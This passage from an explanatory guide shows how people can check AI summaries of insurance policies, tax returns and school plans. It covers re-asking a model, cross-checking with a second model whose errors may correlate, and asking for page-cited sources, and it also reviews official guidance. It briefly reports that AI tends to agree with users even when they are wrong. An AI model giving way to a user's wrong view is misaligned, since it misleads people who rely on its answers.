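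### Asking the same model, a second model or for sources

Asking the same model "Are you sure?" is a weak check because the model may repeat its mistake or give way to the user. CADRE warns that AI tends to agree with people even when they are wrong. Asking the question again in a new conversation is slightly better, because if the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. But matching answers may contain the same mistake.

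Checking a summary with a second model helps only to the extent that the two models make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

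More recent tests also found many shared errors:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.
- *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) is closer to checking a summary, because its models judged claims against fixed evidence. Using a checker from a different model family did not reduce the number of shared errors.

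Other results are more encouraging. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer to only six of 198 science questions and none of 530 maths problems. But in the genuine cases of shared error, the models had made the same mistaken assumption, so their agreement gave no warning. In *Theoria* (2026), checkers built on different methods failed on largely different problems. Accepting an answer only when two checkers agreed raised precision by 4 or 5 points, to 95–96%, but left more than half of the problems undecided.

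Agreement between two models, like agreement between a user and an AI, is less reassuring when both tend to make the same errors. Suppose two models each answer 95% of yes-or-no questions about insurance cover correctly. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong about 0.3% of the time. If the second model repeats 60% of the first one's errors, an agreed answer is wrong about 3% of the time.

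The second model is still worth asking, because it takes only a minute and a disagreement is informative. In the example with shared errors, the models disagree on 4% of questions, and the first model is wrong on half of those. If the models disagree, the owner should read the policy rather than ask a third model to break the tie.

It may also help if the owner gives the second model only the policy and asks for every exclusion, condition and deadline that might apply to a leak, with page numbers, instead of showing it the summary and asking whether it is right. The results from *Theoria* make this look promising, but it hasn't been tested on household papers.

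Asking for sources is useful only if the reader opens them. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without web access. Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong rule or didn't exist. With a policy or school plan, the reader can ask for the page number and exact wording, then search the document for those words. Finding them shows that the AI didn't invent the passage, but another page may still limit it, as page 22 of the homeowner's policy does.

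### What official guidance recommends

Official advice for taxpayers agrees with much of the procedure but is less specific. The US Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?*, updated in January 2026, tells people to review all the information, verify calculations and get professional help if they need it. Maria could review every figure in the agent's summary, confirm the total and still leave out $4,800, because the guidance doesn't suggest comparing the return with last year's.

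The agency also reminds taxpayers that they are responsible for what they file. Blaming the software may not spare them penalties. The Tax Adviser describes a case in which the US Tax Court upheld penalties against a taxpayer who blamed TurboTax for his mistakes. The case concerned the 2011 and 2012 tax years, so it wasn't about an AI agent.

Guidance for parents is more detailed about where to get help. CADRE recommends that parents read the school's notice of procedural safeguards, which explains their rights, and talk to a parent centre or the district's special education director before filing a formal complaint. It warns that complaints written by AI often contain errors or leave out information, which can get them delayed or dismissed. Legg, in *Artificial Intelligence and the IEP Process*, gives a lawyer's warning that AI may misinterpret the law or cite the wrong state's law, and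 advises parents to consult a special education lawyer if possible.

CADRE warns that legal information from AI can be incomplete, but it doesn't explain how to find what is missing. It also tells parents not to enter their child's IEP into an AI tool, because the company may store the data and use it for training. If Leo's mother had followed that advice, she would have had no summary to check. She could still have asked an AI what "below the 25th percentile" means, without naming Leo or his school, and read the page about the aide on her own.
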